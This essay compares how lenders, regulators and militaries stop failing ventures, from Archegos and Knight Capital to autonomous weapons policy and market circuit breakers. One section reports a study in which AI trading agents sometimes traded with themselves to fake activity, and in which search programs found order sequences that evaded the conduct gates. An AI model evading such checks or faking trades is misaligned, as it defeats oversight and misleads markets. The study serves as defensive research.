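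The bank's contract obliged it to make those payments, but it could also have raised the margin at three days' notice. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), in which the British regulator fined the bank £87 million, lists other measures the bank could have taken, such as refusing new trades and declining to renew old ones. An extra $3 billion in margin would have covered more than half of the eventual loss. In February Archegos said it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin, so a demand for $3 billion might not have caused a default. The $6.6 billion figure may have been false, since a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

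Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply in the week of 22 March, and by the 24th it could not meet its margin calls. The next evening it told its lenders that it had $120 billion of positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of capital, and asked them to wait while it sold gradually, but they refused. The lenders lost roughly $10 billion altogether, of which Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

The lenders had accepted a similar delay in 1998. Nobody could sell LTCM's positions quickly, so a firm had little to gain by refusing to cooperate. Archegos held listed shares, which a bank could sell within hours if it moved first. Goldman Sachs sold large blocks on 26 March and reported no material loss. Archegos also had no rescue like the one the Federal Reserve had arranged for LTCM, and its failure did not threaten whole markets in the same way.

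Credit Suisse had recently taken a smaller loss, of $214 million, when another client, Malachite, failed in March 2020 after breaching its limits. Malachite had brought in $6.9 million of revenue over the whole relationship, about a thirtieth of the loss. The bank created the committee in response, but the committee had no duty to act and did not solve the problem.

Governments can also escape a limit by redefining what counts towards it. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president about 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. In 2011 the Obama administration kept American forces in the air war over Libya past that deadline, arguing that their limited role did not amount to "hostilities". The argument may have had legal merit, but it came from the people the limit was meant to restrain, much as Credit Suisse's business side had asked for the milder crash test.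 A limit is harder to evade if a breach automatically stops new commitments and only an outside body can change the definition.

### A forced sale in 2026

Lenders forced another large fund to stop in late July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ran Situational Awareness LP, which invested heavily in AI-linked companies. According to Noqta (2026), citing CNBC, the fund had returned about 439% by the end of June and had leverage of nearly four. AI shares then fell. After margin calls from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a rival firm.

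Public accounts of the AI fund's collapse are still thin, but the collapse they describe resembles LTCM's in several ways. bitfinance's *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* reports that the fund used four main lenders and that each saw only its own part. Other hedge funds reportedly shared what they knew of its holdings and bet against the largest. Most of its investors could not withdraw, so the pressure came from lenders and rivals. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds face margin calls amid AI stock sell-off* describes banks demanding more collateral from other funds with similar bets.

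SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* calculates that with fourfold leverage, a 30% fall in the shares the fund held would cost it 120% of its capital. This is correct only if every position was a bet on rising prices. The fund also bet against some shares, and those bets reportedly lost money too.

Selling to one buyer ended the crisis faster than the takeover of LTCM did. Interactive Brokers notes that the lenders reportedly agreed to the deal and that shares rallied once a forced seller had left the market. Few armies could hand over a half-finished offensive the way a fund can transfer its positions to a buyer with the finances to hold them.

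### Suppliers who can stop a campaign

An army depends on others for money, fuel and ammunition, so its suppliers can act as its lenders. In November 1956 British and French troops landed in Egypt to retake the Suez Canal. Confidence in the pound was collapsing, and the United States would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) while the operation continued. Britain accepted a ceasefire within two days of the first landings, when its troops were only part of the way down the canal. After it agreed to withdraw, the IMF made about $1.3 billion available. Opposition at home and Soviet threats also contributed, but Britain could not easily fight on without American financial support.

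The United States acted for its own reasons, regardless of how good the British plan was, much as a bank does when it makes a margin call. Commanders and their governments cannot rely on a supplier to stop a campaign when it would be best for them. A supplier may also keep funding a failing campaign that serves the supplier's interests.

Legislatures can also cut off funding for a war. In 1973 the US Congress banned spending on combat in Indochina after 15 August, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date. But Congress had funded the war for years while many of its members doubted it, partly because refusing money could look like abandoning soldiers in the field. Credit Suisse delayed for a less sympathetic reason, but both found it hard to use their power to stop because doing so would immediately harm a relationship or a group of people.

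An army's supplier could refuse further support more safely if it held a reserve, much as a lender holds initial margin. Suppose the army needs ten days' worth of fuel to withdraw. If the supplier keeps that much in reserve, it can refuse fuel for a further advance without stranding the troops. The reserve has to grow as the army moves forward, because a longer advance means a longer retreat. A fixed reserve would shrink relative to the need, as Archegos's static margin did while its positions grew.

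Allies that each supply part of a campaign may each set a sensible limit on their own contribution, but as with LTCM's lenders, those limits do not restrain the total. One office needs to add up what all of them have committed and what a withdrawal would require, and share the result with every contributor before the campaign starts.

### Opponents who know the breaking point

LTCM's rivals could trade against it without understanding its models, as long as they knew it would soon have to sell. Similarly, an enemy who learns what loss would make a government withdraw can try to inflict that loss, even if doing so has no military value.

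In January 1994 an informant in Rwanda warned Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the United Nations peacekeepers, that extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers to make Belgium leave. No government had published a limit on the losses it would accept, but the extremists guessed correctly. On 7 April, as the genocide began, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium soon withdrew its contingent, the best equipped in the force, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the mission to about 270 people.

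A known limit can also help an enemy who wants the campaign to continue. If a government will reconsider only after losing 500 soldiers in a month, the enemy can wear down that government's army for years by inflicting 400 losses a month.

A secret limit is harder to exploit but easier to abandon quietly, and almost no one outside Credit Suisse could see its limits. A government could give its limit to a small legislative committee with access to classified information. The committee would learn of any breach, and the government would have to explain any decision to continue to the committee.

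It also helps to choose a limit that the enemy cannot easily trigger. If the limit is a single shocking event, such as the loss of a particular ship, the enemy has a reason to attack that ship. A limit based on several failed predictions about supply, territory and enemy losses would be harder to trigger. Reaching a casualty limit could lead to a review within a few days instead of an automatic withdrawal. The review would need a deadline and a default outcome, both of which the Credit Suisse committee lacked.

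### Who bears the loss

The people who took LTCM's risks lost most of their stake in it, and the firms that had lent to it paid for the takeover. The link between approving a risk and bearing the loss was weaker after Archegos. Credit Suisse's shareholders bore the bank's loss. The bank clawed back some pay, BNN Bloomberg reported, but none of the staff who had approved Archegos's terms could have repaid more than a tiny part of the loss.

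In war, the connection between approving a plan and bearing its losses is weaker still. Ministers and generals approve the plan, and soldiers and civilians die if it fails. An investor chooses a fund and can usually leave it eventually, while a soldier may face prison for leaving. Civilians near the fighting often have no say in either government's decision. No later payment can restore what they lose, so an overseer cannot treat those losses as a risk that people accepted for a return.

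International law gives civilians some protection that does not depend on their consent. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. That limit applies even if the plan is succeeding, so the overseer has to check it separately from whether the strategy works. The limit has the same weakness as a bank's risk limit when the force that wants to attack also makes the estimate.

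Punishing leaders for failure does not necessarily make them stop sooner. Suppose a leader will lose office if an offensive ends now but stay in power if it succeeds. Continuing has a 20% chance of success, and 3,000 more people would die. The leader personally gains from continuing, even if the country would never accept that trade. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection" in the 1990s. A fund manager who receives a share of profits but does not repay losses has a similar reason to take large risks after a bad year. A government that wants to hear early about a failing plan therefore has to make sure that stopping at an agreed limit harms a commander's career less than carrying on past it.

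## Kill switches and what they leave behind

Automated trading firms rely on kill switches, which immediately stop one system from acting further, whereas a market-wide halt stops everyone. A kill switch prevents new orders but does not undo completed trades, and those trades can be enough to ruin a firm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had left one computer out of a software update. This account follows the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

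Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders without stopping if switched on.

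In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Knight installed the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The flag then started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

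The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems had sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The eighth server then began to process customers' orders. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 of these orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff soon saw a very large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or sound alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

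Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Going back to the previous version is a common emergency repair, but that version had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag.

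When Knight stopped the orders, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it did not want. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have and would need to buy back. Stopping the software left these positions in place, and to get rid of them Knight had to trade again at prices its own orders had distorted. In 37 stocks, it had accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

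If prices moved 1% against Knight across the whole $6.65 billion, it would lose about $66 million, and its final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. Knight sold most of the rest to Goldman Sachs at a discount, and within days it needed $400 million from outside investors to survive.

If the positions grew evenly, they grew by about $150 million a minute. An automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within a second and left Knight with a position small enough to sell almost unnoticed. An alert employee who shut the router off after five minutes would still have left about $740 million of unwanted positions.

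Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### What the law requires of trading firms

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The SEC adopted the rule (15c3-5) in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The European Union's nearest equivalent, RTS 6, is more specific and has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018.

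| | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before a trade | Controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated | Firms must cap the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages |
| Kill function | The rule does not name one | Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately |
| Testing | Part of the general duty to have reasonable controls | Firms must test algorithms away from the live market, then introduce them under preset limits |
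| Monitoring | Surveillance staff must get immediate reports of trades | Systems must raise alerts within five seconds |
| Authority | The broker must normally control the limits itself, and its chief executive certifies them each year | Compliance staff must have access to the kill function, or constant contact with someone who does |

RTS 6 also requires a control well suited to a failure like Knight's. After a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee restarts it. Nobody has to understand the fault for this to work. Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they kept trying to diagnose it while it traded.

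The European kill function covers only unexecuted orders. At Knight, it would have cancelled any orders still waiting at the exchanges but left the $6.65 billion of positions untouched. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have an emergency plan for shutting down an algorithm and managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test it every year.

The American rule may soon change slightly. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the SEC proposed in June 2026 to repeal Rule 611, which restricts trading at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. The proposal would also update the Market Access Rule's references to Rule 611, a much smaller change than altering its requirement for limits.

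### Limits outside an AI trading agent

Some brokers now let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. A broker can tell an agent the rules or check each order before it reaches the market. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In half of the simulated sessions, the agent acted as a market maker, offering to buy and to sell. In some sessions, the agent's instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. In others, a gate, which is a program outside the model, rejected certain orders. The only conduct alerts in the study were for self-matches, in which an agent trades with itself and creates a false impression of activity. These are the results for Sonnet, with 30 sessions in each row.

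| Control | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 22.9 |
| Reminder | 2 | 20.4 |
| Gate | 0 | 18.1 |
| Reminder and gate | 0 | 18.7 |

The gate scored zero because it rejected every order that would have matched one of the agent's own. It also reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%, mostly through a separate rule against quoting at too many prices. That rule accounted for 63 of the gate's 89 rejections, and the rule against self-matches for only 16. A narrower gate might therefore have prevented the same violations while reducing trading less. Haiku seldom matched its own orders, and the reminder made it trade less without any detectable benefit.

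A gate can enforce only what its designers thought to measure. One that rejects a single order for 60 lots may accept six orders for ten lots each. A cap on the total closes that gap, but the researchers used search programs to look for others and found sequences of orders that evaded all the conduct rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 evasive sessions in the test, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design evasive sequences, it refused in all 240 rounds, which is reassuring about Sonnet but offers no protection from a search program.

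Another of the gate's rules could trap an agent in a position. If an account has cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 orders in the past 30 minutes, the gate blocks all its new orders but still lets it cancel old ones. An agent that owned 30 lots at that moment could not sell them, and because the sessions lasted only 12 minutes, it would have to hold them to the end. Sonnet triggered this rule at most once, but a real broker would need an exception for orders that reduce a position. Knight could not have recovered either under a switch that blocked all its trading.

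### Runaway weapons and the Patriot shootdowns

Paul Scharre used Knight's collapse as a warning about autonomous weapons in his 2018 book *Army of None*. If a person has to choose each target, a faulty weapon may hit one wrong target before the operator notices. A weapon that chooses its own targets can repeat the mistake until somebody intervenes or it runs out of ammunition. If an army has bought a thousand copies, they may all have the same flaw. The size of the accident then depends on how quickly people can regain control:

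damage before the halt = damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes for the order to take effect)

Knight's loss was so large because the first term was enormous and the firm had made no preparations to shorten the others.

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. This case only partly supports the argument about speed, because people approved the shot. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software.

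The second accident, on 2 April, was more like Knight's failed repair. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. In Scharre's account, a battery then detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, though there was none. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Standby was safe only as long as nobody readied the launchers without knowing which mode the battery was in.

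### What Directive 3000.09 says about disengaging

Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) examines the directive's first major update, issued in January 2023. The updated directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For AI in particular, the Pentagon must keep the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

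The definition of an operator-supervised weapon has the strictest wording, requiring that people be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An off switch alone does not meet this requirement, because operators also need enough time to use it. Knight would have failed to meet it even though its staff could have disconnected the router at any moment.

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the danger of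 a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of their own judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the latest version the Pentagon has made public is still the one from 2023.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require that people be able to disengage systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". The word "illegal" extends the requirement to cases where a weapon does what its commander intended but the action is unlawful.

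None of these texts clearly covers a system that plans a campaign. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that view, it would have to ensure that such software could be switched off, but it would still need another rule for the troops the software had already sent forward.

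### Stopping a plan leaves the army where it is

When an operator deactivates an armed drone, it stops fighting and usually just needs somewhere to land. But if a commander switches off a planning system halfway through an offensive, very little changes on the ground. The units are still where the plan sent them, perhaps under fire, and many of them depend on later steps that nobody will now carry out.

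In September 1944 British airborne troops landed near Arnhem, in the Netherlands, to seize a bridge over the Rhine. They were to hold out for a few days until an armoured column reached them by road. If headquarters had cancelled the operation on the third day, it would have saved the reinforcements that had not yet flown, but the men at Arnhem would still have been surrounded, and halting the column would have removed their best chance of relief. The column never reached the bridge, and only about 2,400 of the roughly 10,000 men escaped, crossing the river in boats on the night of 25 September.

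An order to stop fighting can increase the danger to troops in contact with the enemy, because the enemy does not have to obey it. The troops may need artillery fire, air cover and smoke to withdraw, and a general freeze would forbid all three. The order has to permit actions that reduce the danger, just as a broker's gate has to let a customer sell.

The halt value, what the overseer would be left with after stopping, therefore depends partly on how well the army has prepared to stop. At Gallipoli in 1915, the British commander, Ian Hamilton, warned that he might lose half his force in a withdrawal. His successor, Charles Monro, expected to lose 30% to 40% but recommended leaving anyway. The army then prepared the evacuation as carefully as an attack. In late November troops stopped firing for three days so that the Ottoman defenders would get used to silent trenches. Once the government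 had approved the withdrawal, men left by night over several weeks, and some rigged rifles to fire after they had gone. By 9 January 1916 all of them had left, with almost no casualties.

The generals at Gallipoli badly underestimated the halt value, though their estimate would probably have been right for a sudden, improvised retreat. The actual withdrawal took weeks of work by an army that was still holding its positions, so no kill switch could have produced the same result.

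### Lost and imitated orders

A force that cannot receive a stop order will keep following its last instructions. The Confederate warship *Shenandoah* was still capturing American whaling ships near the Bering Strait in late June 1865, more than two months after the main Confederate army had surrendered. Its captain did not learn for certain that the war was over until August.

One remedy is to have a force stop if it receives no order to continue. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert flew to a point outside the Soviet Union and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. This rule suited aircraft that had enough fuel to go home, but it is much less suitable for an army deep in enemy territory. It also lets an enemy stop the army by jamming its radios.

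Suppose a force is sent a signal each day that allows it to keep advancing, and each signal has a 10% chance of not getting through. If one missed signal stops the force, the chance of an accidental halt within ten days is 65%. If the force stops only after three missed signals in a row, the chance falls below 1%, but a commander who has lost contact and wants a halt may then have to wait three days for it. These figures assume that signals fail independently. An enemy who can jam them for three days in a row can still force a halt.

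An enemy may also send the stop order. In October 1943 German speakers in England began giving false instructions to German night fighter pilots on the frequencies their controllers used. When the Germans switched to female controllers, the British had German-speaking women ready. Such tricks can do harm even when nobody falls for them, because a pilot who has heard false orders may ignore a real one.

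Codes that prove who sent an order reduce both dangers, but checking them takes time, and a unit that has lost its codes cannot confirm a real order. How strict the check should be depends on the halt value. An army still on its own side of a river can obey first and verify afterwards, since a false stop there would delay it by perhaps a few hours, but midway through the campaign it should verify before obeying.

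Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, but it deals with attacks on the wrong target. A planning system also needs protection against being halted at the wrong time.

### Operators who are too slow or too trusting

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could select targets faster than people can verify them. Scharre's reasoning allows a rough estimate of the consequences. Suppose a system directs 100 strikes an hour from a faulty list. If the staff take ten minutes to notice a pattern of wrong targets, 15 to decide and five to get the order through, about 50 strikes will have gone ahead. A rule that the system must stop after every 20 strikes until an officer approves more would cap the number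 at 20, however slow the staff are.

The cap works only if the officer really checks. An officer who has approved the last 200 batches without finding an error will probably approve the next one quickly. Airport security services have the same problem with staff who watch X-ray screens for weapons that almost never appear. Many use software that inserts fake images of weapons and records whether the screener spots them. A headquarters could slip deliberately flawed target lists or plans into the queue. If officers approve most of them, the government has evidence that their approval is a weak safeguard.

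A campaign plan usually unfolds over days, so minutes matter less than they do for strikes. The team in the War College wargame needed an agreed alternative to its flawed plan. Faster alerts would not have helped, because the team already had time to drop the plan.

### What a stop order for a plan has to contain

The answer is different at each stage. The invented river campaign from earlier might need these orders.

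| Stage | If everyone simply stops | Safer order | What the army needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | The army is safe, but its boats are exposed on the bank | Hide the boats and hold the bank | Very little |
| During the crossing | Part of the army is alone on the far side | Bring the leading units back, or send enough troops over to hold the landing place | Boats for the return trip and artillery within range |
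| Midway | Columns sit on the road and use up their supplies | Withdraw to the river along a set route | Fuel for the return and guards at the bridges |
| Outside the city | Forward units are exposed to counterattack | Dig in on the high ground | A working supply route |

Each of these orders is a small plan, and staff officers have to test it like any other, against the actual number of boats and the condition of the roads. A planning system can suggest the orders, but officers must be able to follow the reasoning. They may have to carry out the withdrawal after switching the system off, possibly because they no longer trust it. A commander might reasonably accept an attack that nobody can explain, but an equally opaque withdrawal plan would leave the army dependent on the system just when it may have to do without it.

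The safer order also has to change with the plan. If an AI planner sends a division down a new road, the fuel set aside for its return may now be in the wrong place. Staff should check this before they approve the revision. They should be just as careful about going back to the previous version, because units may have moved since the planner wrote it. A headquarters that returned to yesterday's plan could repeat the mistake of Knight's technicians, who restored old code in a situation it no longer fitted.

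Someone also needs the authority to order a stop. On a military firing range, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, but only the officer in charge may let firing resume. This works well for weapons, because an unnecessary halt usually lasts a few minutes. It would be dangerous for a whole offensive, where a mistaken halt can be permanent. One named officer should have the authority to stop an offensive, with a named deputy in case that officer is killed or out of contact. Both should know in advance what would justify stopping, and neither should need the consent of the people who proposed the plan.

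The space shuttle had such an arrangement for its climb to orbit. NASA had prepared a different response to engine failure for each phase, such as returning to the launch site, landing across the Atlantic or continuing to a lower orbit. In July 1985 an automatic control shut down one of *Challenger*'s three main engines almost six minutes after launch. The engine was healthy, but faulty temperature sensors had made it look dangerously hot. The crew continued to a lower orbit, as the procedure for that phase required. Then a sensor on a second engine began to fail. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, recognised the pattern and told the crew to disable the automatic shutdown, which probably saved the second engine.

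The automatic switch had caused the emergency, and it nearly caused a much worse one. It worked as its designers intended, but it acted on false readings when stopping was more dangerous than carrying on. Howard could overrule it within seconds because she had the authority and had spent long hours in simulators practising for such failures.

An army can practise in the same way. During an exercise, the directors could order a halt at a stage the units do not know beforehand, cut some of the radio links and send one false order. They would then time how long the force takes to reach the safer position. If it takes 36 hours and the columns carry only enough reserve fuel for 24, the stop order will not work, and the planners have to add fuel or move the last safe stopping point earlier.

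## Halting all sides at once: market circuit breakers and proposals for war

A kill switch suits a fault in one system, such as the router that ruined Knight Capital. It helps much less when every system works as its owner intended but their reactions to one another cause damage. Stock exchanges handle that danger with circuit breakers, rules by which a central authority halts trading for all participants once prices cross a threshold. Several writers on military AI want something similar for war, and they usually start from the Flash Crash of May 2010.

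### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down because of the debt crisis in Europe, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index, to protect the value of shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Standing offers to buy E-minis had already fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes, although the company had earlier taken more than five hours to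 sell as many.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. In 14 seconds after 2:45 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Hardly anyone new was buying, but the company's program counted all this trading as market volume and was set to sell 9% of that volume. Those 27,000 contracts alone therefore required it to sell about 2,400 more.

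By 2:45:28 the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. A safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, said the pause followed a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the company's program went on selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. Since the program had not stopped selling, the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to notice how low the price was.

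A second crisis followed in individual shares, and the trading firms' safety devices made it worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, and these stopped at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but so many withdrew together that some shares had no real buyers. Orders to sell at any price, including small investors' stop-loss orders, were matched with placeholder quotes at which nobody had meant to trade. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

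After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. That came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. A sale at 55% below the 2:40 price still stood. Firms complained that they could not tell during the crash which trades would be cancelled. A firm that bought a share cheaply and resold it risked having only one of the two trades cancelled, which gave it a reason not to buy.

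*The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved as they had on the previous three days. The same trading patterns that had been harmless on 5 May did harm on 6 May, so testing each program on its own would probably not have revealed the danger.

### The breakers now in force

The market-wide breakers then in force did not halt trading on 6 May. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current rules permanent, explains that the market fell about 9%, short of the lowest threshold of 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash came 15 minutes later.

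Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2012 and added price bands for individual stocks. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for investors, gives the current rules.

| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All trading halts for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | The same |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | All trading ends for the day |
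| A share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |

The band follows the share's average price over the past five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. The rule prevents sales at a penny, so the exchanges should seldom need to decide afterwards which trades to cancel.

A threshold can go out of date. The first breakers, in 1988, used falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by 1996 the same falls amounted to only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the thresholds, but in October 1997 the breakers still halted trading twice in one day over falls that the industry thought too small to justify a halt.

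The present rules had their first real use in March 2020, when the 7% breaker tripped on four days. Exchanges and regulators opened a shared telephone line before each halt and kept it open until trading resumed. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the order to halt. On all four days, the index fell further after trading resumed. The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but the SEC found the evidence inconclusive, partly because three of the halts came just after the opening, when prices swing most. It concluded only that the halts had worked mechanically and did not appear to have done harm.

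### How a halt can speed up a fall

A breaker can affect prices before it trips. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that traders who expect a halt will trade earlier, which can make prices swing more. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled this "magnet effect" by comparing a market with and without a breaker.

In the model, investors dislike being unable to adjust their holdings while news keeps arriving. If the shares it held fell 5% during a halt, a fund with leverage of four would lose 20% of its capital and be unable to sell. As the index nears the threshold, investors like this sell to avoid the risk, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The lower price brings the halt closer, so more of them sell.

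The researchers then looked for this pattern in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that trading increased and price swings grew as the index approached the threshold, and that the swings grew faster the closer it came. Some of this might have happened without a breaker, since an index gets near the threshold only on days that are already turbulent.

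China briefly used a circuit breaker in January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank, a move of 5% in an index of large Chinese shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January. The Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016) reports that selling intensified after the first pause on 7 January and quickly took the index down another two percentage points. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. A spokesman quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but admitted that it did more harm than good.

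After the first pause, anyone who wanted to sell had to do so before the market fell another two percentage points and closed. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart, and the American market is normally calmer. Wang, Kim and colleagues later judged the Chinese halts a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

The magnet effect is disputed. The American exchanges found no sign of it in March 2020, when each fall that passed 7% stopped short of 13%. Markets Media describes a study by the World Federation of Exchanges in which traders tended to hold back just before a halt. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but the SEC also examined the March 2020 evidence and kept the thresholds. A breaker probably does little harm if its thresholds are far from ordinary price moves and from each other, and China's were probably too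 close on both counts.

Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, told Vereckey that regulators should set thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, and should watch for direct signs of disorder as well as prices. South Korea's breaker has become routine. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 6 November 2026 after its main index fell more than 8%. Yonhap, the news agency that wrote the story, counted it as the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year.

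### The flash war argument

The idea that automated weapons could start or widen a war by reacting to each other is older than the flash crash. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article on regulating autonomous weapons, credits it to the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who wrote in 2004 that such weapons would "create strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them."

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* illustrates the mechanism with two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program set its price for a textbook on fly genetics at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. Starting from $100, the prices would take 52 rounds to pass $23.6 million, the price the book reached in April 2011. Either program would have been sensible if the other seller had not been using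 a similar one.

In the article's military version, two countries have cyber defences that automatically hit back at the source of an attack. One intrusion leads to a counterattack, which the other side's defences treat as a new attack. Officers who notice in time may still be unable to end the exchange, because whichever country stops first leaves itself exposed and neither can rely on the other to stop too.

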